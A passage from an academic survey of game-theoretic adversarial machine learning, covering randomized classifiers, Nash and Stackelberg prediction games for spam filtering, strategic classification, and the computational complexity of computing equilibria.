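Rota Bulò and colleagues randomize over a continuous range of classifiers instead of two. Their randomized prediction game keeps the two players' objective functions from a prediction game but has each player choose a probability distribution. The defender picks a mean and a spread for every weight of a linear SVM, and the attacker picks a mean and a spread for every feature of every altered input. The weights and features are drawn from normal distributions with these means and spreads, and each player minimizes the average value of its objective. To compute these averages, they treat the classifier's score as normally distributed, which is reasonable when the score sums many features. They search for an equilibrium with extragradient descent.

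They tested the resulting classifier in the experiments described earlier for the Nash SVM, averaging over five repetitions:

- **Handwritten digits.** Each image had 784 pixels. Without an attack, all the classifiers caught almost 100% of the "malicious" digits. Under attack, the randomized game did about as well as the Nash SVM at telling 1 from 3, and about as well as the minimax filter Invar-SVM at telling 6 from 7.
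- **Spam.** With 1,000 words as features, only the randomized game and Invar-SVM were more robust than an ordinary SVM.
- **PDF malware.** The data were 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files, described by 114 keywords. The same two methods were clearly more robust under attack but caught slightly fewer malicious files without one.

Rota Bulò and colleagues leave open how much of this robustness comes from randomizing, but their cost functions suggest that little of it does. The SVM loss for a spam message with score z is max(0, 1 − z), so a message with a score of 1 has no loss. If random weights give it a score of 0 or 2 with equal probability, its average score is still 1 but its average loss is 0.5. Because the loss is convex, drawing the weights at random can never do better than using their average, and the game also penalizes spread directly. The same is true of the attacker's cost,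 so both players do best with the smallest spread allowed, which in the experiments was a variance of one millionth for each of the defender's weights. The gains over the Nash SVM probably come from other differences between the methods, such as their loss functions.

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove a related result for zero-sum games. The defender doesn't need to randomize if the loss and the set of classifiers are both convex. But they also note that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error count when an attacker can alter inputs. Randomizing can therefore still help the defender make fewer errors.

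### The debate over adversarial examples

Researchers have argued about this mostly in connection with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier misclassifies them. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines a randomised classifier as a rule that assigns each input a probability distribution over classes. An ordinary classifier is the special case in which, for each input, one class has probability 1.

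*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) shows that the game has no pure equilibrium if the attacker pays even a small penalty for altering images. Such an attacker alters only images close enough to the boundary between two classes to be pushed across it. A strip on each side of the boundary then loses its own images and fills with altered images from the other class. The defender now does better by switching the labels in the strips, after which the old attack is no longer the best one. Without the penalty, an attacker might move every image towards the boundary for no benefit, and the game can then have a trivial equilibrium.

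Pinot and colleagues also prove that some mixture beats any single classifier in the worst case. To build it, they find the best attack on the original classifier, find the classifier that best resists that attack, and choose randomly between the two classifiers. They illustrate the gain by counting successful attacks in a small diagram. The original classifier allows 8. Adversarial training prevents 5 of these but makes 4 new ones possible, for a total of 7. With an even mixture, 2 of the original attacks always succeed, while the other 6 and 3 new ones succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5.

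In 2020, Pinot and colleagues reported an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a randomised classifier that used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on images that fooled the first, 20% of the time. Under a version of the PGD attack adapted to mixtures, it classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for adversarial training alone.

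The reported 55% is probably too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. Suppose the first network then classifies 42% of images correctly, like the adversarially trained network in the comparison, and the second makes no mistakes. The mixture's accuracy would be 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%. This is below the reported figure, so the attack in the experiment was probably not the strongest available. The theorem is unaffected, but the real gain was probably smaller than 13 points.

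Pinot and colleagues let only the defender randomize, but Meunier and colleagues use a small example to show why the attacker should too. Half the data are negative and lie at 0 on a line. The rest are positive, half of them at −1 and half at 1. The attacker may move each point by up to 1. One classifier calls only points below −1/2 positive, and the other calls only points above 1/2 positive. Under attack, either classifier alone gets everything wrong. If the defender draws between them evenly, a negative point moved to 1 or −1 fools only one of the two, and the error rate falls to 3/4. If the attacker always moved the negative points to 1, the defender could respond by always using the first classifier, which would lower the error rate to 1/2. The attacker prevents this by tossing a coin to decide whether each negative point moves to −1 or 1. The example works only if the defender has just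 these two classifiers, since one that called every point negative would be wrong only half the time.

More generally, Meunier and colleagues prove that who moves first in this zero-sum game doesn't matter if both sides randomize. The lowest error rate the defender can guarantee equals the highest the attacker can force without seeing the classifier. Approximate equilibria therefore always exist, and an exact one exists if the defender mixes over a finite set of classifiers.

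Meunier and colleagues found a much smaller practical gain than Pinot and colleagues had reported. Mixtures of two to four networks beat a single adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10 by just over one percentage point, without losing accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about 4 times as long with two networks and 12 times as long with four. Meunier and colleagues kept the better of two runs for each set-up and said the amount of computation the experiments required made precise conclusions difficult.

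*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) argues that earlier algorithms for computing mixed equilibria are impractical for this problem. Some do not allow for a limit on the attacker's changes, and others have to store every strategy that either player has used during training.

Randomized smoothing, a different use of randomness, has become more common. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes it as adding random noise to an input many times and averaging the classifier's answers. With normally distributed noise, this can guarantee that no alteration below a certain size changes the result. Smoothing uses randomness to find a stable average, whereas a defender who draws a classifier at random wants to prevent the attacker from predicting the outcome. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) names smoothing and adversarial training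 as the two broad approaches to robustness and does not include drawing from a mixture of trained models. For nonlinear classifiers, however, enough smoothing to remove the weak spots also causes many errors.

### Retries and explanations

The error rates in this debate are averages over a single attempt, but many attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the defender draws a classifier independently each time, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 31/32, or about 97%.

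Whether repeated attempts defeat the defence depends on how much the attacker loses when one fails. In the game with the lenient and strict filters, the attacker loses 1 for each failed attack. At equilibrium, an attacker who keeps trying until one attack succeeds fails once on average, which cancels the gain of 1 from the success. If the attacker loses nothing by failing, it can attack every time without risk, and the provider's best response is to run the strict filter permanently. Randomising is therefore more promising where detection means losing an established account than where a spammer can open a new one for free.

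The defender can also draw a filter less often. If a provider draws one once a week, resending the same message on the same day doesn't help the attacker. But the attacker then has a week to work out which filter is running, using test messages of the kind that Lowd and Meek studied. Retries and tests are unnecessary if the attacker has an input that fools every classifier in the mixture. Vorobeychik and Li point out that such an input succeeds whatever the probabilities, but add that it may be hard to find.

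Random decisions are also hard to explain to the people they affect. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) argues that a classifier used for critical decisions should always give the same input the same label. For classifiers that add random noise to their inputs, it proposes fixing a set of random draws in advance and using them for every decision. With enough draws, the resulting deterministic classifier very likely has an error rate under attack closely related to the random one's. This works when the noise is meant to make the classifier stable, but it cannot replace a mixture that is meant to be unpredictable. In the server example, the defender has a one-in-four chance of flagging a user with three accesses, while any fixed rule would flag such users either always or never.

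A random threshold can be fairer than a fixed one by giving people with similar scores similar chances of acceptance. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), which studies decisions about people who adapt to the classifier, defines a randomized threshold classifier by a probability distribution over thresholds. Suppose a lender accepts applicants who score above a threshold drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7. Applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 then have acceptance chances of 47.5% and 52.5%, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 would reject the first and accept the second. However, two applicants with identical scores can now get opposite decisions, and the only reason the lender can give the rejected applicant is the random draw.

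## Stackelberg equilibrium when the classifier is deployed first

The mixed equilibria above assume that neither side sees the other's choice. But spammers can test a deployed spam filter, so it rarely stays fully hidden. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore treat the filter as a first move, which the attacker sees in full before responding.

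### What commitment is worth

Moving first can help the defender, as the earlier game with a lenient and a strict filter shows. Suppose the provider publicly commits to running the strict filter with probability q. An attack earns the attacker 1 − 2q on average and staying away earns 0, so the attacker stays away if q is just over 1/2. The provider's average payoff is then 3 − q, or just under 2.5. At the mixed Nash equilibrium, q is almost the same, but the provider gets only 1.5.

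The provider does better by committing, because it then cannot return to the lenient filter once attacks stop, so the threat of the strict filter stays credible. Deploying a filter works as a commitment only if changing it would be slow or expensive.

Commitment also lets the provider benefit from heavier penalties. If a failed attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 3 instead of 1, the expected payoff from an attack is 1 − 4q. The provider can then deter attacks with q just over 1/4, for a payoff of almost 2.75. At the Nash equilibrium, the heavier penalty does not change the provider's payoff.

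These figures assume that the attacker knows q but not which filter is running. If a test message reveals the current filter, the attacker will attack whenever the lenient one is running, and the provider's average payoff falls to 2q. The provider then does best by always running the strict filter, for a payoff of 2. That is still more than 1.5, but a visible, fixed classifier can also be worse than a secret mixture. In the earlier server example, the defender got −3.8 per attacker with the best fixed classifier and −2.8 with the mixture.

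Attackers also need time to learn q. If q is 0.51, they need about 10,000 observations to distinguish it from 1/2 by two standard errors, a common test for ruling out chance. If q is 0.6, about 100 observations are enough, and the provider's payoff is still 2.4. A provider that wants to deter attackers should therefore run the strict filter noticeably more often than the calculated minimum.

### Ties

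At exactly q = 1/2, the attacker earns 0 whether or not it strikes. The provider gets 2.5 if the attacker stays away and 0.5 if it strikes, so the provider's result depends on how the attacker breaks the tie. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) describes the two main conventions. The attacker breaks ties in favor of the defender (here, the provider) in the optimistic solution and against the defender in the pessimistic one.

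An optimistic provider sets q to 1/2 and expects 2.5. A pessimistic provider must set q slightly higher. Its payoff can get as close to 2.5 as it likes but never reach it, so it has no best choice. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.501 breaks the tie and lowers the payoff by only 0.001. The same adjustment works whenever a small change in the defender's strategy makes the attacker strictly prefer the reply that the defender wants.

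### The Stackelberg prediction game

Brückner and Scheffer keep the linear filter and the two cost functions of the static prediction game, but let the attacker see the weights w before altering the emails. Given w, the attacker chooses the altered emails x′ᵢ to minimize

Σ aᵢ M(w·x′ᵢ) + ρ_A · (1/n) Σ ½‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The defender chooses w to minimize its own cost after the attacker's best reply. If the attacker has several best replies, the defender plans for the one that is worst for itself. This is a bilevel problem, because the defender's optimization contains the attacker's. Such problems are hard in general, but the attacker's part has a simple solution here.

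Once w is fixed, the attacker can treat each email separately. At the lowest cost, the slope with respect to x′ᵢ is zero:

aᵢ M′(w·x′ᵢ) w + (ρ_A/n)(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) = 0

M′ is the slope of the attacker's loss. Rearranging gives

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, where τᵢ = −(n aᵢ/ρ_A) · M′(w·x′ᵢ)

The attacker therefore shifts every email along the weight vector w, because any change at right angles to w would add to the penalty for disguise without affecting the score. A shift of τᵢw changes the score by τᵢ‖w‖², so the single number τᵢ describes the attacker's reply to each email. In the service provider's mail, this replaces 541,713 unknowns per email, one for each feature, with one.

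The result requires M to be smooth and convex. The attacker must also be free to give features any value, so the model allows fractional and negative word counts. The attacker then has exactly one best reply for each email, so ties cannot occur. The defender must still choose w and all the τᵢ together, and this joint problem is not convex, so a standard solver may stop at a local optimum that is not the best solution overall.

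A defender at a Nash equilibrium takes the altered emails as given when choosing w, while a Stackelberg defender knows that larger weights make disguise more effective. Doubling all the weights makes the same τᵢ change the score four times as much, so the Stackelberg defender has an extra reason to keep the weights small.

### Linear and logistic attackers

In the simplest version, the attacker's loss is the score itself, M(z) = z, so its slope is always 1. If each cost factor aᵢ is 1/n, ρ_A is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, then τᵢ is −1/4 for every email, and every score falls by 0.5. A spam message that scored 0.3 now scores −0.2 and gets through the filter.

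The defender can allow for this shift during training. The training targets for an ordinary SVM are a score of at least 1 for spam and at most −1 for honest mail. To meet those targets after the shift, the original spam has to score at least 1.5 and the original honest mail at most −0.5. Brückner and Scheffer show that this is equivalent to an existing method, the SVM with uneven margins. They use the game to explain why the margins should be uneven and to link the difference to the attacker's costs. As ρ_A grows, the shift shrinks towards zero and the method becomes an ordinary SVM.

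A defender who can also move the threshold can cancel a uniform shift exactly by blocking everything above −0.5 instead of 0. The best weights are then those of an ordinary SVM. An attacker with linear loss and equal cost factors therefore affects how strict the filter should be, but not how much weight it should give each word.

With the logistic loss from the Nash model, M(z) = log(1 + e^z), the shift depends on the score. The table uses the same numbers as the linear example.

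| Original score | After linear attack | After logistic attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.54 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| −3 | −3.5 | −3.02 |

The logistic attacker hardly changes emails that the filter would deliver anyway, which is more realistic for honest mail. In a simulation by Brückner and Scheffer with ρ_A = 4, this attacker added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for honest mail. With ρ_A = 64, it left honest mail unchanged and still changed about 16 words per spam message. But like the Nash attacker, it wastes effort on messages that score 3.

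### Results on spam

Brückner and Scheffer tested three versions of the game on the same four email collections used to test the Nash filters, again with 80 batches of later mail. In the third version, the attacker's loss is the negative of the defender's. Each cell lists the Stackelberg filter's significant wins, then its significant losses.

| Attacker's loss | Ordinary SVM | Ordinary logistic regression | Invar-SVM | Nash logistic regression |
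|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 69, 6 | 57, 5 | 30, 18 | 16, 14 |
| Linear | 54, 6 | 48, 6 | 23, 20 | 17, 33 |
| Worst case | 50, 8 | 29, 0 | 10, 39 | 2, 57 |

All three versions beat the ordinary filters. The worst-case version did worst of the three, which again suggests that real spammers are not trying to do as much harm as possible. The linear version trained faster than the other game models.

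The logistic version beat the Nash filter in 16 batches and lost in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. In theory, moving first should never hurt this defender, because it could always choose the Nash weights, and the attacker's only best reply would be the Nash reply. But the emails all came from archives, and no spammer in the data had seen or responded to any of the filters, so these tests could not show the value of moving first. They show only which simulated attacker better predicted changes in spam that happened independently of the filters.

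### Exact solutions for squared losses

Later researchers found the best overall solution for games in which both players have squared losses. These games are better suited to predicting a number than to making a yes-or-no decision. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a health insurer that sets premiums from what customers report about themselves, while customers adjust their reports to pay less.

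For each record x, the customer wants the prediction to be z and has a cost of γ times the squared change to the record. The derivation is the same as before, and the prediction after the customer's reply is

(w·x + αz) / (1 + α), where α = ‖w‖²/γ

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the customer's target. If the honest premium is $1,000, the customer wants $600 and α is 1/3, the premium is $900. Larger weights raise α and move the premium closer to the target.

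The insurer wants these averages to be close to the true values, but α depends on w, which makes the problem non-convex. Bishop and colleagues solved it in 2020 by repeatedly halving an interval containing the lowest achievable loss. Each halving required solving a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization over matrices that takes a lot of computation. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that this method needed about 30 of these programs per problem in its tests. The paper proves that one is enough and then simplifies that program further, which makes the solution as much as 20,000 times faster.

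The 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues replaces w and α with new variables:

u = 2w / (√γ(1 + α)) and v = (α − 1) / (α + 1)

The squares of v and of all the entries of u add up to 1, so u and v together form a point on the unit sphere. The predictions are now linear in u and v, so the insurer only has to solve an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution constrained to that sphere. In a test with 15,000 records and 30,000 features, where one entry in a thousand was non-zero, this took 0.24 seconds, compared with 1,082 seconds for the 2021 method.

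Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, alternate between a step that ignores the sphere and a step that moves the result back onto it. On a problem of the same size but with a tenth as many non-zero entries, their method took 0.68 seconds and the solver from the 2022 paper took 1.35 seconds. With 90,000 records instead of 15,000, their method took 8.97 seconds and the older solver took 2.78 seconds.

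Solving the game is therefore no longer the main obstacle for this family of models, but the insurer still has to know γ and each customer's target. The experiments simulated the targets and set γ to 0.1, so they measured how well the algorithms solve the game but not how well it describes customers.

### Following the attacker's gradient

Naveiro and Ríos Insua offer a more general method, which works for many smooth payoffs as long as the attacker has a single best reply. One of their examples, reduced here to one number per player, shows what the defender has to calculate. The defender chooses d and the attacker then chooses b, with these payoffs:

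- defender: −7d − b²
- attacker: −3(b − d)²

The attacker's best reply to the defender's choice d is b = d. A defender who treated b as fixed would gain 7 from every reduction of d by 1, and so would keep reducing it without limit. The game therefore has no equilibrium if both choose at once. A defender who takes the reply into account gets −7d − d², which is highest at d = −3.5.

Most games have no formula for the attacker's reply. Naveiro and Ríos Insua simulate an attacker who improves the attack in many small steps, and calculate how the final attack would change if the defender's choice changed slightly. One method stores every step and works backward from the last, which is fast but uses a lot of memory. The other works forward, updating the calculation at each step, which needs little memory but gets slower when the attacker has more options.

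One experiment tested the backward method on 4,898 white wines. A producer predicts quality from 11 measurements, and a rival alters the measurements to pull every predicted score towards zero. The simulated rival chose about 36,000 numbers, 11 for each wine in the training set, and training took 132 seconds on average. As the rival's incentive to cheat increased, the error of ordinary regression rose, while the game-trained model's error stayed almost constant. This is the most favourable case for the method, because the rival's objective was exactly the one the producer had assumed.

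### Attackers with several best replies

*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that the attacker have a single best reply. The defender assumes that the attacker breaks ties between equally good replies in the way that harms the defender most. The attacker controls how often each of 1,000 words appears in newly generated spam. In the 2025 model by Benfield and colleagues, the attacker instead alters existing messages, subject to the minimum similarity described earlier.

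Both papers train their models on the oldest 2,000 items in a collection and test them on later years, using spam and fake Amazon reviews. On spam, the 2024 model never beat an ordinary classifier up to 2001 and usually did worse. From 2003 on, it beat Brückner and Scheffer's model every year with at least one setting for the amount of generated spam. The best settings were 5% and 7.5% of the spam in the training set, and 25% was the worst in almost every year. On the reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's model did better from 2004 to 2006, and the 2024 model matched or beat it from 2007 on.

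This comparison makes the new model look better than it would in practice, because it uses the best setting for each year, which a provider could not know in advance. The results also depended heavily on the starting point of the search. The similarity limit in the 2025 model largely removed this dependence, so performance varied much less across 100 random starts. A limit of 0.9 gave the worst typical results. A limit of 0.999 did better, so the simulated attacker was most useful when it could barely change its messages.

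Assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the way that is worst for the defender probably explains little of the improvement. Both papers prove by example that ties can occur, but in those examples the filter gives the tied replies the same scores, so they harm the defender equally whichever one the attacker picks.

The solution method also doesn't clearly separate moving first from moving simultaneously. Its equations require that the defender cannot gain from a small change in w while the attacker's data stay fixed, and a Nash equilibrium requires this too. In the game with payoffs −7d − b² and −3(b − d)², no pair of choices satisfies this condition, although the Stackelberg solution is d = −3.5. Benfield and colleagues derive their equations under technical assumptions that this game does not meet. Their results are better evidence for the value of simulating a more flexible attacker than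 for the value of moving first.

### When the attacker moves first

In some models, like that of Kantarcioglu and colleagues, the attacker commits first instead. In the lenient-or-strict game, if the attacker commits to attacking with a probability below 1/2, the provider's best reply is the lenient filter. The attacker therefore attacks just under half the time, and every attack succeeds.

| Who commits | Strict filter | Attacks | Provider's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
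|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | just over 1/2 | never | almost 2.5 | 0 |
| Nobody | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Attacker | never | just under 1/2 | just over 1.5 | almost 0.5 |

Each side gains by leading, but only if it can keep its commitment. Many independent spammers would find this difficult because, while the filter is lenient, each gains by sending more spam, and together they soon exceed the level at which the provider switches to the strict filter.

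Brückner and Scheffer object that an attacker who leads reveals how the data will change before the defender chooses a classifier. The defender then only has to train an ordinary classifier on the altered data, which removes most of what makes the problem adversarial. The objection is convincing for evasion of a finished filter. Poisoning is different because the attacker alters the data before training starts. Benfield and colleagues cite Mei and Zhu's model of such attacks, in which the learner is the follower. A provider that retrains after every campaign is somewhere in between, since a spammer planning a long campaign has to consider how the provider will retrain the filter in response.

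### Respondents who mean no harm

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects adapt to them, such as loan applicants, students, or the insurance customers who slightly distort their reports. The decision-maker usually moves first, as in a Stackelberg prediction game, but the people who respond include some whom an accurate classifier should accept. The insurance customers are not criminals, and many of them would deserve a fair premium even if they reported accurately.

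Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with a true credit score of at least 0.6. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and each increase of 0.1 in the score takes effort worth 0.5. Applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to 0.2 to get a loan. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 0.6, everyone with a true score above 0.4 gets in. If it sets the cutoff at 0.8 instead, it accepts those with true scores above 0.6 and nobody below, so its decisions are accurate again. (An applicant at exactly 0.6 is indifferent, which is another tie.)

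This is the same correction as moving a spam filter's threshold to cancel a uniform shift, but here the people who pay for it are ones the bank wants to accept. An applicant with a true score of 0.65 has to spend 0.75 to get a loan worth 1. A spam filter's owner can ignore what spammers spend on disguise, but a bank that measures only the accuracy of its decisions would also ignore what qualified applicants spend.

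The response may also change the true class, which evasion models keep fixed. Applicants who raise their scores by paying off debts become safer borrowers, and the bank may want to encourage them, but those who do so by moving debts to accounts the bank cannot see are no safer than before. A cost function that depends only on how far the score moved does not distinguish between the two.

### Choosing between Stackelberg and Nash

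At a Nash equilibrium, the attacker has not seen the classifier but knows the defender's costs well enough to predict it. In the Stackelberg model, the attacker sees the classifier, so it does not need to know the defender's costs. Brückner and Scheffer count this as an advantage, along with the fact that the Stackelberg game does not need a unique equilibrium. In both models, the defender still has to know the attacker's costs.

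Real attackers usually have partial knowledge of the classifier. They can run long series of tests, like those of Lowd and Meek, against a large provider with free accounts, so the Stackelberg assumption is more accurate there. It is less plausible for a filter that protects a small company or changes every few days. Testing a fraud detector is more expensive if each failed attempt uses up a stolen card, and in such cases the Nash assumption may be the better approximation.

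A defender who wrongly relies on the Nash model is underprotected, because the attacker can aim at the classifier's actual weights, as in the tests of the Nash SVM by Rota Bulò and colleagues. Wrongly relying on the Stackelberg model reduces accuracy, because the defender prepares for replies that attackers cannot work out. In the linear example, moving the threshold to −0.5 blocks honest mail that scores between −0.5 and 0, and the provider gets little in return if spammers never learn the weights. But the provider can measure this loss on held-out mail before deployment, whereas the weakness of the Nash filter appears only under attack. A defender who doesn't know how much attackers can see therefore has some reason to prefer the Stackelberg model, unless false positives do serious harm.

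That reasoning applies to fixed classifiers. Relying on deterrence is riskier because it works only if attackers know the defender's policy. A provider that runs the strict filter 60% of the time gets a payoff of 2.4 if attackers know this and stay away, but only 0.6 if they don't know and attack every time. Running the strict filter all the time yields 2 if attackers stay away and 1 if they attack every time.

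## What makes these games hard to compute

A defender who has chosen between the Nash and Stackelberg models still has to compute the solution. Three quantities largely determine how hard this is:

- the number of strategies each player has
- the work it takes to find one best response
- the kind of problem that remains once a solver can find best responses, which may be a set of linear inequalities or a search through a vast number of combinations

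The intrusion-detection game of Dritsoula and colleagues is unusually easy to compute in all three respects. A short list of thresholds can represent all the classifiers, each player can find a best response by comparing a few payoffs, and linear programming gives the equilibrium.

### How quickly strategies multiply

Suppose a filter checks each email for 10 words and records only whether each word is present. It can receive 2^10 = 1,024 inputs. A classifier labels every input as spam or legitimate mail, so there are 2^1024 possible classifiers, a number with 309 digits. An attacker who can turn any input into any other has 1024^1024, or 2^10240, possible rules for which input to turn into which. An eleventh word would double the number of inputs and square the number of classifiers.

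Dalvi and colleagues concluded that computing Nash equilibria for these games will generally be intractable. The number of strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The best methods they knew for non-zero-sum games could take exponential time in the number of strategies, so the total time could be triply exponential in the number of features. The players would also need to know the exact probability of every possible input.

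Dalvi and colleagues did find one special case they could solve, in which changing a given input into another either costs the attacker 1 or is impossible. They state, without printing the proof, that an equilibrium exists in every game of this kind and that the time needed to compute one grows only polynomially with the number of possible inputs. Ten words give 1,024 possible inputs, but 1,000 words give 2^1000, so the result helps only when there are few features.

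Best responses can be much easier to find than the number of strategies suggests. Both payoffs are averages over inputs, so an attacker facing a fixed classifier can choose the best disguise for each input separately. With 10 words, this means comparing 1,024 options for each of 1,024 inputs, or about a million comparisons. A defender facing a fixed attack rule can also label the inputs one at a time, if it can use any classifier and there is no penalty for measuring features. With 1,000 words, neither player can go through every input, so a solver needs a shortcut, such as rounding in the knapsack problem that a spammer faces against naive Bayes.

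### Nash equilibria in a payoff table

Most complexity results for games assume a table of both players' payoffs, with a cell for every pair of strategies. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows polynomially with the size of its description, which here is the payoff table. All but the last two rows below concern two-player games in this form.

| Solution wanted | Game | Difficulty |
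|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Zero-sum | Polynomial |
| Nash equilibrium | General | PPAD-complete |
| Whether an equilibrium with given minimum payoffs exists | General | NP-complete |
| Correlated equilibrium | General | Polynomial |
| Best commitment | One known type of attacker | Polynomial |
| Best commitment | Several possible types of attacker | NP-hard |
| Best commitment | Linear bilevel problem | Strongly NP-hard |
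| Exact value | Zero-sum, with a short program for the payoffs | EXP-complete |

In a zero-sum game, the defender looks for the mixture with the highest guaranteed payoff v. Each possible attack adds one linear inequality, which requires the mixture's average payoff against that attack to be at least v. Maximizing v is therefore a linear program, and Khachiyan showed in 1979 how to solve linear programs in polynomial time.

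This does not work for general games, because the attacker may not want to lower the defender's payoff. At a Nash equilibrium, each player mixes only strategies that are best responses to the other's mixture. Given the set of strategies each player uses, a solver can find the probabilities from linear equations and inequalities. But two players with 20 strategies each have about a trillion possible pairs of sets. The Lemke–Howson algorithm avoids checking them all by following a path that ends at an equilibrium, but in the worst case the path is exponentially long.

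The class PPAD ("polynomial parity argument in a directed graph") captures this kind of search. It is defined using a network of one-way links in which every point has at most one link in and one link out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find its end or an endpoint of another path. Such a point must exist because the path is finite. A short program lists the neighbours of any point, but the number of points can be exponential in the program's length, so following the path may take too long.

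*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) defines a problem as PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and is among the hardest problems in it. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proves it for two. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes how the proof constructs a game whose equilibria imitate the network's program gate by gate. A polynomial-time method for finding equilibria would therefore solve every problem in PPAD.

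*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a technical reason why finding a Nash equilibrium cannot be NP-complete. NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to whether a game has a Nash equilibrium is always yes. A provider might instead ask whether any equilibrium keeps its losses below a certain amount. *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* (Schoenebeck and Vadhan, 2012) cites earlier proofs that this kind of question is NP-complete.

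Accepting an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies, makes the problem only somewhat easier. For a fixed ε and payoffs between 0 and 1, a method by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta takes time n^O(log n/ε²) for n strategies per player, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. Chen and colleagues proved that the problem is still PPAD-complete if ε has to shrink in proportion to a power of 1/n. These are worst-case results, and researchers have found a polynomial-time method for games with random payoffs. If the game is strategically zero-sum, the defender can also rescale it and use linear programming.

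A correlated equilibrium is easier to compute. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution and privately tells each player which action to take, and neither player can gain by disobeying. Each possible act of disobedience gives one linear inequality in the joint probabilities, so a linear program can find an equilibrium. In the earlier game with two pure equilibria, the mediator could toss a coin to choose between the lenient filter with plain spam and the strict filter with disguised spam. The provider would average −3 and the spammer 2, and their actions would never be mismatched.

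Spammers and email providers have no such mediator, but a defender who commits first can send the signals itself. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) study a leader who commits to a strategy, to payments that depend on the outcome, and to signals about its own action. They find that the best combination of these takes polynomial time to compute for any number of players. But for Dalvi and colleagues' game, a method that is polynomial in the number of strategies would still take doubly exponential time in the number of features.

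### Why commitment can be easier than equilibrium

In *Adversarial AI*, Vorobeychik (2016) compares adversarial machine learning to security games, in which a defender first allocates protection and an attacker then responds. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute, in polynomial time, the best mixture of actions for a defender to commit to when a table lists the payoffs. For each attacker action, their method solves a linear program to find the defender's best mixture among those that make that action the attacker's best response. The defender then picks the best of these mixtures.

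In the earlier game where the attacker either attacks or stays away, the program for staying away gives the optimistic solution, with a payoff of 2.5 for the provider. The program for attacking considers only mixtures that run the strict filter at most half the time. These give the provider at most 0.5 against an attack, so the provider chooses the optimistic solution. Only the attacker must play a best response, so the solver avoids the search over pairs of sets that makes Nash equilibria hard to find.

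The task becomes much harder if the defender does not know which type of attacker it faces. A spammer, a fraudster and a saboteur may respond to the same mixture in different ways, but the defender must choose one mixture for all of them. The extended method solves a linear program for every combination of responses. With 10 types and 5 actions each, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

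Commitment also becomes harder to compute when the attacker chooses amounts instead of picking from a list. Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, shows how this can happen even if every cost and constraint is linear. Suppose the defender chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the attacker responds with the largest y that is at most x and at most 1 − x, which is the smaller of the two. If the defender needs y to be 0, x has to be 0 or 1. A linear bilevel problem can therefore contain any number of yes-or-no choices, which makes it as hard as optimization over whole numbers. It is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when its numbers are small, so rounding them does not help as it did with the knapsack problem.

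The two commitment results are consistent. If a solver knows which corner of the attacker's set of options contains a best response, the rest of a linear bilevel problem is again a linear program. A solver can check each option listed in a table, but a few dozen linear constraints can define a shape with billions of corners. Buchheim uses the reduction to a linear program to show that the yes-or-no version of the problem is in NP.

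Solvers often replace the attacker's problem with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at its solution. According to *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), this replacement is exact if the attacker's problem is convex and meets a further technical condition. But the KKT conditions include either-or requirements, and 30 of them allow about a billion combinations. Solvers usually encode these requirements with yes-or-no variables and a large constant that caps certain quantities. If the constant is too small, it can exclude the true solution. Buchheim shows how to compute a safe constant in polynomial time, although it may be far larger than necessary. Many practitioners use methods that may miss the best overall solution, and in linear bilevel problems even checking that a solution is locally best is NP-hard.

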